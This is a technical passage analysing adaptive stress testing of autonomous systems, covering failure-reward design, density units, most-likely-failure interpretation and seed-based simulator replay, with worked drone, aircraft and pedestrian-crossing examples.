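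The drone with R_E = 0 is a counterexample, because the two lines of the derivation have different solutions for it. Before the replacement, the highest return is −5.10, for the gusts 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which don't make the drone fail. After the replacement, that run scores 0.033 − 1.69 = −1.65, and the highest score is 0.0044, for the single gust of 3, which does cause a failure.

Part of the claim does hold. All failing paths receive the same bonus, so the bonus cannot change their order. Whatever the value of R_E, the failing path with the highest return is the most likely failure path. If ℓ* is its log-likelihood, it also beats every run without a failure exactly when

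$$R_E > \max_{\text{runs without a failure}} (\ell - d) \; - \; \ell^*.$$

Lee and colleagues acknowledge this condition when they write that the difference between R_E and −d must be "sufficiently large", but they don't say how large.

For the drone we can calculate it. The best run without a failure balances offset against likelihood. A gust contributes a quarter of its size to the final offset if it comes first, half if it comes second and all of it if it comes last. Each metre of offset adds 1 to the return, and a gust of size x lowers the log-likelihood by x²/2. The best gusts are therefore 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which give a final offset of 1.3125 m:

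$$\ell - d = -2.757 - 0.656 - 1.688 \approx -5.10.$$

The best failure is the single gust of 3, with ℓ* = −0.919 − 4.5 ≈ −5.42. The best failure in two steps uses gusts of 1.2 and 2.4 and scores −5.44, and the best in three steps scores −6.19. The bonus must therefore exceed −5.10 + 5.42 ≈ 0.32. With a smaller bonus, even a perfect search would return a run in which the drone had drifted 1.3 m and was still flying safely.

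In practice, testers generally set R_E to 0, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020). Whether that works depends on the scale of the miss distance. If the tester measures the drone's miss distance in feet rather than metres, a zero bonus is enough. The best run without a failure then stops just short of 3 m, with a return of about −6.19, and the gust of 3 has a higher return.

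Zero was probably enough for ACAS X as well. Two aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision are always at least 100 feet apart, so a run without a failure loses at least 100 points if the distance is in feet. The two-aircraft failures for which Lee and colleagues report densities have log-likelihoods of −37 and −40. To score higher than these failures, a safe encounter would need a log-likelihood more than 100 higher, and so a density over 10⁴³ times as large.

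A tester can also choose a safe bonus without solving the whole problem. Since d is never negative, no run without a failure can score more than the log-likelihood of the calmest possible run, which is −2.76 for the drone. Suppose the search has found one failure, with gusts of 1, 1.5 and 2 and a log-likelihood of −6.38. Any bonus above −2.76 + 6.38 ≈ 3.62 ranks this failure above every run that doesn't fail. The most likely failure path is at least as likely as this one, so it also ranks above them.

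A bonus that only just satisfies the condition can also leave a failure scoring below a safe run. With R_E = 0.5, the same failure scores −5.88 and the safe drift scores −5.10, so an algorithm that keeps only its highest-scoring path would discard the failure. The simplest precaution is to save every failing path separately, whatever its return.

Very large bonuses can hurt algorithms that learn from average returns. Suppose the bonus R_E is 10,000. If 20% of random continuations from one opening fail and 10% from another, the openings' average returns differ by about 1,000. A difference of 5 in log-likelihood, a factor of about 150 in likelihood, is small by comparison. The search then favours openings from which failure is easy to reach, which may not lead to the most likely failure.

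### Reversed signs in the general version

Koren and colleagues penalize runs without a failure by α instead of giving a bonus to runs with one. This has the same effect as a bonus of the same size, because only the difference between the two final rewards matters. If α is infinite, even a very unlikely failing path scores better than any path that doesn't fail. They consider this clear, but it doesn't hold if α is finite and disturbances follow a bell curve, because some failing paths are then so improbable that they score worse. The margin at the crossing is very large, though. With the first study's penalty of 10,000 and at most 100 steps, a run with a collision would have to lose an average of more than 100 points per step to score worse than a run without one.

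The signs are a more serious problem for anyone who programs the formula as published. The reward at an ordinary step contains −g(a), and Koren and colleagues recommend a g(a) proportional to log P(a). In their cartpole example, g(a) is the log of the density, so subtracting it rewards rare disturbances. The agent would receive +5.42 for a gust of 3 and only +0.92 for still air. They also describe the step reward as proportional to the negative log-likelihood and say that this promotes likely actions, but it would promote unlikely ones.

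In the crossing example, g(a) is a distance from the average action, so the minus sign is correct, but the constants have the wrong sign. Koren and colleagues give α = −1 × 10⁵ and β = −1 × 10⁴, so −α − βf(s) becomes a *reward* of 100,000 for avoiding a collision, plus 10,000 for each unit of distance between the car and the pedestrian.

The same formula and negative constants appear together in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. The survey by Corso and colleagues contains a related sign error. It defines the reward as the negative of a cost but includes log p in the cost without a minus sign, so minimising the cost would favour unlikely disturbances.

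These are almost certainly errors in the write-ups rather than in the experiments, because an agent paid to avoid collisions would hardly have found so many. The first crossing study, by Koren and colleagues, has consistent signs. With α and β positive, a version that does what all these authors intend is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run has ended in } E \\ -\alpha - \beta f(s) & \text{if it has ended outside } E \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

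### A stand-in that changes the ranking

The crossing studies do not use log p itself. They use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its mean μ, relative to its usual spread. With a covariance matrix Σ, it is

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\mathsf T} \, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}.$$

For a single number, M is simply the number of standard deviations from the mean. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* calls it a proxy for likelihood, and Corso and colleagues describe it in their reward-augmentation study as related to the log-probability. For a Gaussian distribution, the exact relation is

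$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2} M(x)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The missing square matters once the search adds up many steps. For the pedestrian, drifting by one standard deviation in each of ten steps is about 20 times as likely as a single swerve of four.

| Penalty per step | One swerve of 4 | Ten drifts of 1 | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|
| M²/2 (exact, up to a constant) | 8 | 5 | drift |
| M | 4 | 10 | swerve |
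| log(1 + M) | 1.6 | 6.9 | swerve |

The first crossing study used log(1 + M) as the penalty, and the later ones used M. Both penalties reverse the order, so a search that maximised these rewards perfectly could return a sudden swerve even when a gentler, likelier collision existed. Using M²/2 takes no extra computation and restores the correct order for paths of equal length if Σ stays the same.

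### Hints that move the optimum

The hint f(s) applies only to runs that end without a failure. It can change how quickly the search finds failures, and a badly scaled hint can give a safe run the highest reward, but it can't change how the failing runs rank against each other.

The hint h(s) is riskier, because the agent collects it at every step, including on the way to a failure. Suppose the tester adds 0.1 points per metre of offset after each gust that doesn't end the run, to steer the search towards runs where the drone leaves the line. The single gust of 3 still scores −5.42, since it ends the run at once. The path with gusts of 1.2 and 2.4 passes through an offset of 1.2 m and gains 0.12 points, so its score rises from −5.44 to −5.32, which makes it the highest-scoring failure instead of the single gust.

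Potential-based shaping gives the agent a hint at every step without changing which path has the highest total reward. It rewards changes in a quantity Φ rather than its level. The agent receives Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, and Φ is zero in every final state. Along any path, these rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for all paths from the same start. In the example, the agent would gain 0.12 by the time the drone reaches 1.2 m and lose it at the end of the run.

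Some testers have no likelihood to protect. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell test a driving program on a simulated highway. The agent picks one of five manoeuvres, such as braking or changing lane, for each of the eight nearest vehicles, and a realistic probability for every combination would be hard to obtain. They replace log p with a score from a neural network that people have trained by labelling states as dangerous or safe:

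$$(1 - \sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h(s)$$

Here μ is the network's average danger prediction and σ² is the variance of its predictions. When its predictions are uncertain, more of the reward comes from h(s), a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead.

Du and Driggs-Campbell checked the failures against Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. In one of two starting configurations, the median share of unsafe states in a failure path rose from 21% with the distance measure alone to 32% with the trained network. The car behaved unsafely for longer before these failures, which makes them useful to an engineer, but nothing in the reward makes them likely. Du and Driggs-Campbell also warn that it is hard to design a hint by hand without limiting which failures the search can find.

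### Comparing two systems

A developer may want to know where a new system fails and the old one does not. For this purpose, Lee and colleagues extended the method to *differential adaptive stress testing*. The search drives two copies of the simulator with the same random seeds, one containing the system under test and the other a baseline. If the first system fails and the baseline does not, the return is

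$$G = R_E + d^{(2)} + \ell^{(1)} + \ell^{(2)},$$

where d⁽²⁾ is the baseline's miss distance and the two log-likelihoods come from the two simulators. If neither fails, the return is −d⁽¹⁾ + d⁽²⁾ + ℓ⁽¹⁾ + ℓ⁽²⁾.

Lee and colleagues describe the result as the most likely path on which only the system under test fails. Maximizing the reward isn't quite the same as finding that path, because d⁽²⁾ varies among such paths. If distances are in feet, one extra foot of separation in the baseline simulator adds as much reward as making the path 2.7 times as likely. The search will therefore favor a much less likely failure if the baseline avoids it by a wide margin.

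The failure bonus also needs to be larger here to rank failures above misses. Suppose that in one encounter the new system avoids a collision by 600 feet and the old one by 5,000 feet, which gives 4,400 points before the log-likelihoods are added. In another, the new system fails and the old one avoids a collision by 700 feet, which gives R_E + 700. If the log-likelihoods are equal, the failure ranks first only if R_E exceeds 3,700. Capping d⁽²⁾ would limit both effects, and replacing d⁽²⁾ with a constant would remove them, but the search would have less guidance.

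### Rewards paid at the end of the run

Some systems can't be tested one step at a time. Moss and colleagues tested the part of a flight management system that predicts an aircraft's path from a complete flight plan. The search chooses waypoints and winds one after another, but the software needs the whole plan before it can calculate anything. Running it on partial plans would have taken too much computation, so they called it once, at the end of each run, and gave the entire reward then.

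Moving the log-likelihoods to the end of the run doesn't change the best path. With a discount factor of 1, the return is the same whether the agent receives ℓ step by step or all at once. But the agent learns later which disturbances lowered the return.

Moss and colleagues also changed what the reward measures. Theirs is zero until the end of the run and then

$$R = \begin{cases} 100\,(\log p - d) & \text{if the run fails} \\ \log p - d & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

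A failure here is a turn whose stated length differs by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from its angle and radius. The miss distance is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between this threshold and the largest discrepancy D in the flight path:

$$d = 100 \log\left(\frac{10 \text{ ft}}{D}\right).$$

It is positive for small discrepancies and becomes negative once they exceed 10 feet. The factor of 100 was chosen to bring d into the same range as the log-likelihood, so that neither would dominate the other.

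By design, this reward favours severe failures as well as likely ones, because d keeps falling as a failure gets worse. A failure with log p = −60 and d = −200 scores 14,000, while one with log p = −100 and d = −300 scores 20,000, so the search favours the second although the first is e⁴⁰ times as likely.

Multiplying by 100 can also steer the search away from failures, because it lowers a failure's score when log p − d is negative. For example, a mild failure with log p = −60 and d = −10 scores −50 × 100 = −5,000, while a safe flight plan with log p = −60 and d = 10 scores −70. At that likelihood, the search would avoid any failure with a discrepancy below about 18 feet. Moss and colleagues caution that their reward may not suit other problems. It was workable for theirs because discrepancies could be huge, with miss distances below −1,000 in the worst cases.

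## What does “most likely failure” mean when disturbances are continuous?

Every exact gust value, including 0 m and 3 m, has probability zero because a continuous disturbance can take infinitely many values. Only a range of values has a positive probability. For the drone, whose gusts follow a standard normal distribution in metres, a gust between 2.95 m and 3.05 m has a probability of 0.00044. The *density* at a point is the probability of a narrow range around it divided by the width of that range, so at 3 m it is 0.00044 divided by 0.1 m, or 0.0044 per metre.

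*Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, a primer on Bayesian statistics, points out that a value with zero probability can still occur, since some value always does. It adds that the ratio of two densities shows how much more to expect values near one point than values near another. In this sense, still air is e^4.5 ≈ 90 times as likely as a gust of 3 m.

Unlike a probability, a density has a unit. In *Data analysis recipes*, Hogg (2012) states that the unit of a density over several variables is the inverse of the product of the variables' units. If gusts are measured in metres, the density of a single gust is per metre, and the density of a path with three gusts is per cubic metre. Adaptive stress testing multiplies one density per step and compares the products, even when the paths have different lengths.

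Lee and colleagues describe one such product, 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for a near mid-air collision, as an "unnormalized measure of likelihood of occurrence". It is a density, not a chance of one in 10¹⁷. Another of their encounters, in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not, has a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. If that were a probability, this one exact sequence of pilot commands would be more probable from its starting point than all near collisions together are in an average encounter (1.744 × 10⁻⁴).

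### Changing the unit changes the ranking

For a failure of the drone at a given step, the most likely gusts are those with the smallest sum of squares that still produce an offset of 3 m. If w_i is the share of each gust that remains in the final offset (1 for the last gust, 1/2 for the one before it, and so on), the smallest possible sum of squares is 9/Σw_i², and the best log density for a failure at step n is

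$$\ell_n = -\frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi) - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{9}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The most likely failure at step 3, for example, has gusts of about 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29 m. If we measure everything in tens of metres instead, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1 and the density of each gust becomes ten times as large, so the log density of a path rises by log 10 ≈ 2.30 per gust. Changing from metres to centimetres lowers it by log 100 ≈ 4.61 per gust.

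| Unit of length | Failure at step 1 | Failure at step 2 | Failure at step 3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| centimetre | −10.02 | −14.65 | −20.00 | step 1 |
| metre | −5.42 | −5.44 | −6.19 | step 1 |
| ten metres | −3.12 | −0.83 | +0.72 | step 3 |

The drone and the wind are the same in every row. In metres, the first two failures are so close that a unit 2% longer would reverse their order. Within a column, the choice of unit makes no important difference, because it shifts all paths of that length equally.

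The last entry is positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. When log densities are above zero, each calm step adds to the agent's score, so the agent can raise its score by prolonging the run. Three steps of still air now score +4.15 before the miss distance is subtracted. To rank the best failure above every safe run, the failure bonus must exceed 0.32 in metres but about 3.1 in tens of metres.

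This could easily have happened in Koren and colleagues' pedestrian-crossing simulation. They set the spread of the pedestrian's sideways acceleration to 0.01 and that of the other five disturbances to 0.1. The log density of a perfectly calm step is about +10.6 if these are standard deviations, and about +2.5 if they are variances. Both values are positive, so an agent rewarded with the log density would have gained by postponing the collision. They instead used a penalty based on the Mahalanobis distance, which has no unit.

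The aircraft results use densities. Lee and colleagues describe a TCAS failure at 40 seconds, with a density of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, as more likely than one at 50 seconds, with a density of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Their simulator advances in one-second steps, so the second path has ten more steps. If the density includes one vertical speed per step, in feet per second, converting to metres per second would multiply the density by 3.28 for each step. The longer path's density would then grow by a factor of 3.28¹⁰ ≈ 145,000 relative to the shorter path's. The original ratio is only about 68,000, so the failure at 50 seconds would have the higher density.

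Even encounters of equal length may not be comparable. Once a simulated pilot responds to an advisory, the vertical speed follows the advisory and only the turn and airspeed commands remain random. If the program leaves the fixed vertical speed out of the product, the product contains fewer densities when the advisory comes early than when it comes late.

The same problem occurs in probabilistic programming languages, in which people write statistical models as programs. *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs, 2021) gives an example that estimates a person's height. The program draws a height from a distribution around 1.7 m and, in half of its runs, also uses a measurement of 2.0 m. The average is about 1.81 m, but when Jacobs rewrote the program in centimetres, it was about 170 cm. The averages differ because the weight of each run with the measurement includes an extra probability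 density, whose value depends on the unit.

### Ways to make the scores comparable

Jacobs's remedy is to replace densities with the probabilities of small intervals. A tester could choose a width for each disturbance, such as 10 cm for a gust, and score a gust by the probability of the 10 cm interval around it. The drone's three best failures then score −7.72, −10.04 and −13.09 in any unit, because the tester converts the width too.

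The width now affects the ranking instead. Each gust multiplies the score's underlying probability by roughly the width, so narrow intervals penalise long paths. In the limit of infinitely narrow intervals, the shortest failure always ranks highest. Jacobs's arithmetic for this limit treats the product of two infinitely small probabilities as negligible beside a single one. A failure caused by a first gust of 30 m would then rank above one caused by gusts of 1.2 and 2.4 m, which is absurd for stress testing. The width should therefore reflect a difference that matters in practice. For example, 25 feet would be a natural width for an altitude error because TCAS and ACAS X receive the other aircraft's altitude in steps of that size, but wind has no such natural step.

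Another option is to divide each density by the highest density the disturbance can have. For the drone, a gust of x then contributes −x²/2, and still air contributes 0. The three failures score −4.50, −3.60 and −3.43, so the slowest one ranks first whatever unit the gusts are measured in. This score measures how unusual the disturbances have to be and ignores how long the failure takes, so a failure that follows ten calm steps scores the same as one that happens at once.

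For Gaussian disturbances, this normalised score is −M²/2, where M is the Mahalanobis distance. It has a weakness when the spread depends on the state. If gusts are five times as variable between buildings as over open ground, the most likely gust scores 0 in both places, even though a 10 cm range around it is only one-fifth as probable between the buildings.

The tester can also give all paths the same length, for example by filling the steps after a failure with the most likely disturbance. With still air added up to step 3, the drone's failures score −7.26, −6.36 and −6.19 in metres. These are the normalised scores shifted by a constant, so the order is the same. It may be simpler to report the best failure for each failure time and not rank them against each other. That needs no new score, but the search must run separately for each failure time, or at least keep separate records.

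Equal length doesn't remove every ambiguity, because the most likely disturbance also depends on the scale used to measure it. Jacobs gives the example of sound, which engineers measure either as energy or in decibels, a logarithmic unit. Suppose the logarithm of a disturbance's strength follows a standard normal distribution. The most likely strength is 1 on the logarithmic scale but e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 on the ordinary scale, because equal steps in the logarithm cover a narrower range of small strengths than of large ones. The most likely disturbance differs even though both scales describe the same distribution. A claim to have found the most likely failure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the variables used to measure the disturbances.

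Many simulators also mix continuous disturbances with discrete ones. A pilot might ignore an advisory with probability 0.1, or follow it after a delay drawn from a continuous distribution. Ignoring the advisory contributes only a probability to the path's likelihood, while following it also contributes a density for the delay. Radul (2020), in *The Base Measure Problem and its Solution*, describes this as a general problem with software that doesn't state what a density is measured against. He proposes using one standard measure of size for points, lengths and areas, and explicit formulas for comparing densities of different dimensions.

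### The most likely path and the most probable kind of failure

The objective of adaptive stress testing singles out one path, but Sitorus and colleagues describe the aim as finding the "most likely failure modes". A failure mode is a kind of failure, such as a drone drifting out over several gusts. Its probability is the density integrated over the infinitely many paths it contains, so the mode containing the path with the highest density may not be the most probable mode.

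With gusts measured in metres, the drone's most likely failure path is a single gust of 3 m. But only 0.27% of runs fail at the first step, compared with about 0.70% at the second and 0.81% at the third, so a single gust accounts for about 15% of failures. These figures are probabilities, so they are the same in any unit. Later failures are more common because many combinations of gusts can cause them without any gust being extreme.

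The difference between peak density and total probability can be far greater on longer paths. Suppose two kinds of failure each depend on 40 disturbances. The best path of kind A has a million times the density of the best path of kind B, but each disturbance in A must fall within a range half as wide as in B. The narrower ranges alone make A less probable by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹². A's higher density offsets a factor of only a million, so B is still roughly a million times as probable. An engineer who fixes the failure with the highest density could leave the more common one in place.

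Some researchers therefore study the *failure distribution*, which is the disturbance model restricted to runs that fail. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) estimates this distribution over failure trajectories. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) notes that the distribution also gives the single most likely failure. The distribution can't be recovered from that failure alone, since one path contains no information about how many similar paths also fail.

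### Why the most likely path is untypical

In a run with 50 independent gusts, the most likely path has no wind, because each gust has its highest density at zero. But the sum of the squared gusts averages 50 across runs, with a standard deviation of 10. The probability of a sum below 10 is about one in six billion, so a tester will practically never see a run that resembles the most likely one.

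A run with a sum of squares of 50 has a density e⁻²⁵, or about 10⁻¹¹, times the peak density. But far more sequences have a sum near 50 than near 0, because a sum near 0 requires all 50 gusts to be close to zero at once.

Failure paths have the same property. If the drone's runs last up to 50 steps, the most likely path that fails at the last step has almost no wind for about 45 steps, then gusts that roughly double each time, ending with 0.28, 0.56, 1.13 and 2.25 m. The squares of its gusts sum to 6.75. For runs that actually fail at the last step, this sum averages somewhat above 50, because their earlier gusts are as strong as in any other run.

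The most likely path is useful because it leaves out these incidental gusts. An engineer can see at once that only the last few gusts matter and that they all push the same way. But the path doesn't show what a recorded failure would look like.

Koren and colleagues observed this at the pedestrian crossing. They expected sensor errors to be very sparse in the most likely collision, and their neural network found such a path. Their tree search left small errors throughout the run. When the pedestrian started 4 m away, its best path scored −38, and it would have scored −15 without the errors. These errors are a flaw under the method's objective, but a real car's sensors have some error at every step, so a collision with no errors would be unusual. An engineer can check whether the difference matters by replaying the path with ordinary sensor noise and counting how often the car still collides.

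Hogg makes a similar point about data analysis, where researchers often report the single most probable value of an unknown quantity. He considers this value useful only when given with a width, so that the two approximately describe the whole distribution. For a failure path, the width corresponds to how far each disturbance can change before the failure disappears. Two paths of equal length and density can differ greatly in width, and the wider one accounts for more of the real risk.

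### Does the most likely failure bound the risk?

No failure path has a higher likelihood than the most likely one, so Koren and colleagues describe that path's likelihood as "a bound on the likelihood of failures". It does not bound the probability that the system fails.

We can calculate that probability for the drone. If runs continued after a failure, the drone would be at least 3 m from the line with probability 0.0027 after one step, 0.0073 after two and 0.0088 after three. These figures add up to about 0.019, which is an upper bound on the total probability of failure because the sum counts some runs more than once. Counting each run only once gives a total of about 0.018.

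The highest density of any failure path is 0.0044 in metres, less than a quarter of the total. In tens of metres it is e^0.72 ≈ 2.06, more than any probability can be. Neither figure bounds the risk. If the drone flies for 50 steps instead of three, the probability that it fails at some point rises to about a third, but the most likely failure path in metres is still a single 3 m gust at the first step, with the same density of 0.0044.

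With intervals instead of densities, the probability of the most likely failure is a lower bound on the total probability of failure. Any first gust between 3.0 and 3.1 m makes the drone fail, and such a gust has a probability of 0.00038. The total is about 47 times larger. To get an upper bound, a tester would have to multiply the probability of the most likely failing path by the number of failing paths, which is usually enormous and unknown.

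For independent Gaussian disturbances, the most likely failure path is enough to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. In the drone's three-step runs, every failure has a sum of squared gusts of at least 6.86, and this stays true if we also draw the gusts that would have followed an early failure. Three standard normal gusts reach that sum with probability 0.077, so the drone's failure probability is at most 0.077. This bound is only about four times too high. But for 50 gusts, the smallest sum that causes a failure is 6.75, and the bound is practically 1 because almost every run exceeds that sum, whether it fails or not.

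## How can the search work when the simulator hides its state?

In 2015, Lee and colleagues tested a compiled prototype of ACAS X. It had two functions they could call, one to initialise the program and one to advance it by a time step. Neither gave access to the memory the program kept between calls. TCAS, the baseline in their later comparison, was also a compiled program with the same inputs and outputs.

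Without that memory, the agent can't observe the full state. The search also can't restart the simulator from the middle of a promising run to try another continuation, because it has no saved state to load.

### A simulator steered by seeds

Simulators usually get their random numbers from a *pseudorandom number generator*. Its numbers look random, but the same starting value, called the *seed*, always produces the same numbers.

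In a *seed-action simulator*, the agent supplies a seed x̄ at each step instead of a disturbance x. Lee and colleagues define the Step function as follows:

1. The simulator sets its generator to the seed x̄.
2. It draws a disturbance x from the disturbance model p(x | s).
3. It calculates the likelihood ρ = p(x | s), the failure flag e and the miss distance d.
4. It moves to the next state, which overwrites the old one.

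Step returns ρ, the flag e and the miss distance d, but not the state or the disturbance. Both e and d describe the state *before* the move, so the search must call Step once more after a run ends to collect the final reward. A 50-step run therefore takes 51 calls, and the simulator must be able to handle the extra one.

In the drone example, suppose seeds 41, 7 and 902 produce gusts of 1, 1.5 and 2 m. The agent observes only that the sequence [41, 7, 902] ends in a failure with a log-likelihood of −6.38. It doesn't see the gusts or the drone's offset.

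The same seed can produce different disturbances in different states. If gusts were five times as variable between buildings, seed 41 would typically produce a gust of 5 m there instead of 1 m. It would still produce the same gust every time the drone was in the same state.

### Why a list of seeds can replace the state

If g stands for the simulator's way of turning a seed into a disturbance, a time step is

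$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\; g(s_t, \bar{x}_t)\big).$$

Nothing on the right-hand side is random once the agent has chosen the seed. Every run starts from the same s₀, so the seeds used so far determine the present state, including any memory inside the system under test. Lee and colleagues therefore use the list of seeds as the state of the decision process:

$$\bar{s}_t = [\bar{x}_0, \dots, \bar{x}_{t-1}].$$

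Treating the list of seeds as the state satisfies the Markov assumption, because the next state is the current list with one new seed appended, and the list also determines the reward.

Using lists of seeds in place of the state means the search can't recognise when two runs have reached the same situation. Gusts of 1 and 1.5 m take the drone to an offset of 2 m, and so do gusts of 0 and 2 m. An agent that saw the offset could apply what it learned after the first pair to the second, but one that sees only the seeds has to learn the two cases separately.

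### Replay and its cost

The search returns to an earlier state by calling Initialize and then Step with each seed on the list. Reaching step 30 again takes 30 steps of simulation.

Suppose the search tries one new continuation from each of the 50 decision points in a 50-step run. With replay, every continuation takes a full run, for a total of 2,500 steps. If the simulator could save and restore its state, the search would simulate only the remaining part of each run, for a total of 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 steps. Replay therefore roughly doubles the work. The ratio is much higher if the search looks only one step ahead from each point, which takes 1,275 steps with replay and 50 with saved states.

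The 2020 algorithm simulates every run from start to finish anyway, so the amount of simulation it needs is easy to predict. With the settings used for two aircraft, 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps take at most 100,000 steps, plus one call to Initialize and one extra call at the end of each run.

The 2015 algorithm instead chooses one seed, then searches again from the state that seed leads to. If it made 2,000 runs before each of 50 decisions and continued every run to step 50, it would need 5 million steps, including 2.45 million steps of replay.

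The 2015 pseudocode also contains a mistake. It replays the run only up to the last seed it has settled on. After that, it follows seed sequences it has already tried by looking up their stored rewards, without calling Step. When the search then tries a new seed, the simulator is still at the earlier state, so the seed is applied in the wrong place. The accompanying text describes replay correctly, and the 2020 version avoids the problem by calling Step for every seed.

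### What seeds save the engineer

Large simulators often consist of many modules, each with its own memory. Exposing the full state would require every module to export and reload its memory. Lee and colleagues use seeds instead, which requires only a way to set the simulator's global random seed.

Seed-action simulators are also easy to combine. The two simulators in differential stress testing receive the same seeds, so together they form a larger seed-action simulator. Lee and colleagues could therefore use their search algorithm unchanged.

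### What breaks a replay

Replay works only if all randomness comes from the seeded generator. A module that seeds its own generator from the clock would behave differently on each replay.

The system under test can be random too. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies an elevator dispatcher whose simulator is deterministic. The dispatcher assigns elevators with a genetic algorithm, a search method that uses random choices, so the same passenger traffic can produce different assignments. A tester could control those choices with the same seed, but the likelihood ρ would then have to include them, or the search would not penalize unlikely choices.

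Some variation involves no random numbers. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) trace much of it to the order in which a computer carries out its calculations. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The rounding is repeatable, but if several threads run in parallel, the operating system may schedule them differently each time, which can change the order of the additions.

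Timing can have a larger effect. Game engines often set the length of the next physics step to the time the last video frame took. On a busy computer, frames take longer, so the simulated car moves in larger steps.

Chance and colleagues repeated identical scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. Vehicles and pedestrians deviated from their average positions by up to 59 cm, which could turn a collision at a pedestrian crossing into a near miss. Deviations stayed within 1 cm, the limit the researchers consider acceptable for testing, only when the computer's load was at most 75% and the run stopped at the first collision.

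Later studies suggest the problem is common. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA may give inconsistent results because of unintended variation in the simulator. Valle and colleagues add two sources of variation typical of robots: message delays between software components and differences in how long a neural network takes to process an image.

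The chance of a mismatch grows with the length of a replay. If each step has a 1% chance of going differently, a 50-step replay matches the original run with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. In the other 39% of replays, the search attributes results from a different state to the list of seeds it replayed. It may also report a failure that an engineer can't reproduce by replaying it.

A tester can check for this before a search by running one list of seeds many times and comparing the outputs. If 100 replays agree, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of replays of that list differ. Other lists may still be less stable, and the hidden memory may differ between replays without yet affecting the outputs.

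If the replays disagree, running the simulator with a fixed time step and a single thread removes many of the causes but slows the simulation. Another option is to run each candidate several times and compare the results statistically, as Valle and colleagues do when they shorten failing tests. Ten runs per candidate would increase the 100,000-step search to a million steps.

### What the search gives up

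Neighboring seeds can produce very different gusts. Seed 41 may produce a gust of 2.3 m and seed 42 a gust of −0.7 m. If a gust of 2.3 m leaves the drone 10 cm short of failing, an agent that sets gusts directly can try 2.4 m, but one that sets seeds has to try another seed without knowing what gust it will produce.

Suppose the drone is at an offset of 1.2 m with one step left. It needs a gust of at least 2.4 m to fail, which about one seed in 122 produces. Gusts that large average 2.73 m, so a typical successful seed overshoots the most likely failure by about 33 cm. After ten successes, or about 1,200 draws, the smallest overshoot is about 3 cm. The search therefore needs many draws to get close to the best gust, and those draws improve only this one step.

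A search over seeds also can't group similar disturbances, because two nearly equal disturbances can come from unrelated seeds. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* uses a search that relies on this grouping. It treats similar disturbances at the same time step as one case and keeps the better run for each case. It also returns to earlier states by replaying the disturbances themselves, although replaying seeds would work for that step too.

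Engineers also lose a way to simplify failures. Valle and colleagues use *delta debugging*, which removes parts of a failing test to see which ones the failure depends on. A tester who controls the disturbances directly can set a sensor error to zero and rerun the test, but there is no known seed for "no sensor error". Removing a seed from the list shifts later seeds to earlier steps, where they may produce different disturbances.

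### How rare disturbances limit the search

Lee and colleagues choose new seeds uniformly, so the simulator draws disturbances from the disturbance model, as in direct Monte Carlo simulation. Contrived disturbances are therefore rare from the start, but so are the disturbances that a failure may depend on.

Suppose a failure requires a disturbance with a probability of one in a million at one step. In 2,000 runs, the search draws at most 2,000 disturbances for that step, so its chance of drawing the required one is at most 0.2%. A 95% chance would take about 3 million draws. An agent that chooses disturbances directly could select it and receive a lower reward.

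Seeds work much better if the failure needs several moderately rare disturbances in a row. Suppose it needs three, each with a probability of 1%. Direct Monte Carlo simulation takes a million runs on average to get all three. If the miss distance immediately shows whether each step succeeded, a search can keep the first success and redraw only the second step, then the third. This takes about 100 draws per step, or 300 in total. The search needs fewer draws because it reuses successful early steps, although each draw is no more likely to help than before.

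A real search is less efficient because it must also revisit old seeds to judge how good they are. With the settings Lee and colleagues used for two aircraft, the search would try only about 320 different seeds at the first step in 2,000 runs. In the drone's most likely failure, the first gust is 3 m. There is about a 58% chance that at least one of the 320 seeds produces a gust of 3 m or more in either direction.

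A search that uses seeds therefore finds only the best of the paths it samples, which explains why the tree search's paths at the pedestrian crossing still contained small sensor errors. Only about one seed in 25,000 produces four sensor errors for a pedestrian that are all within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, and the search would need such a seed at nearly every step to find a path with almost no sensor error.

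With two pedestrians, one seed sets all twelve numbers. Koren and colleagues found that their tree search sent the uninvolved pedestrian on a needlessly unlikely path, and they attribute this to the shared seed. If one seed in 100 moves the first pedestrian usefully and one in 100 leaves the second nearly undisturbed, only one in 10,000 does both. A separate generator for each pedestrian would let the search choose the two movements independently. This fits Lee and colleagues' definition of a seed as a vector of integers.

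### Choosing disturbances without seeing the state

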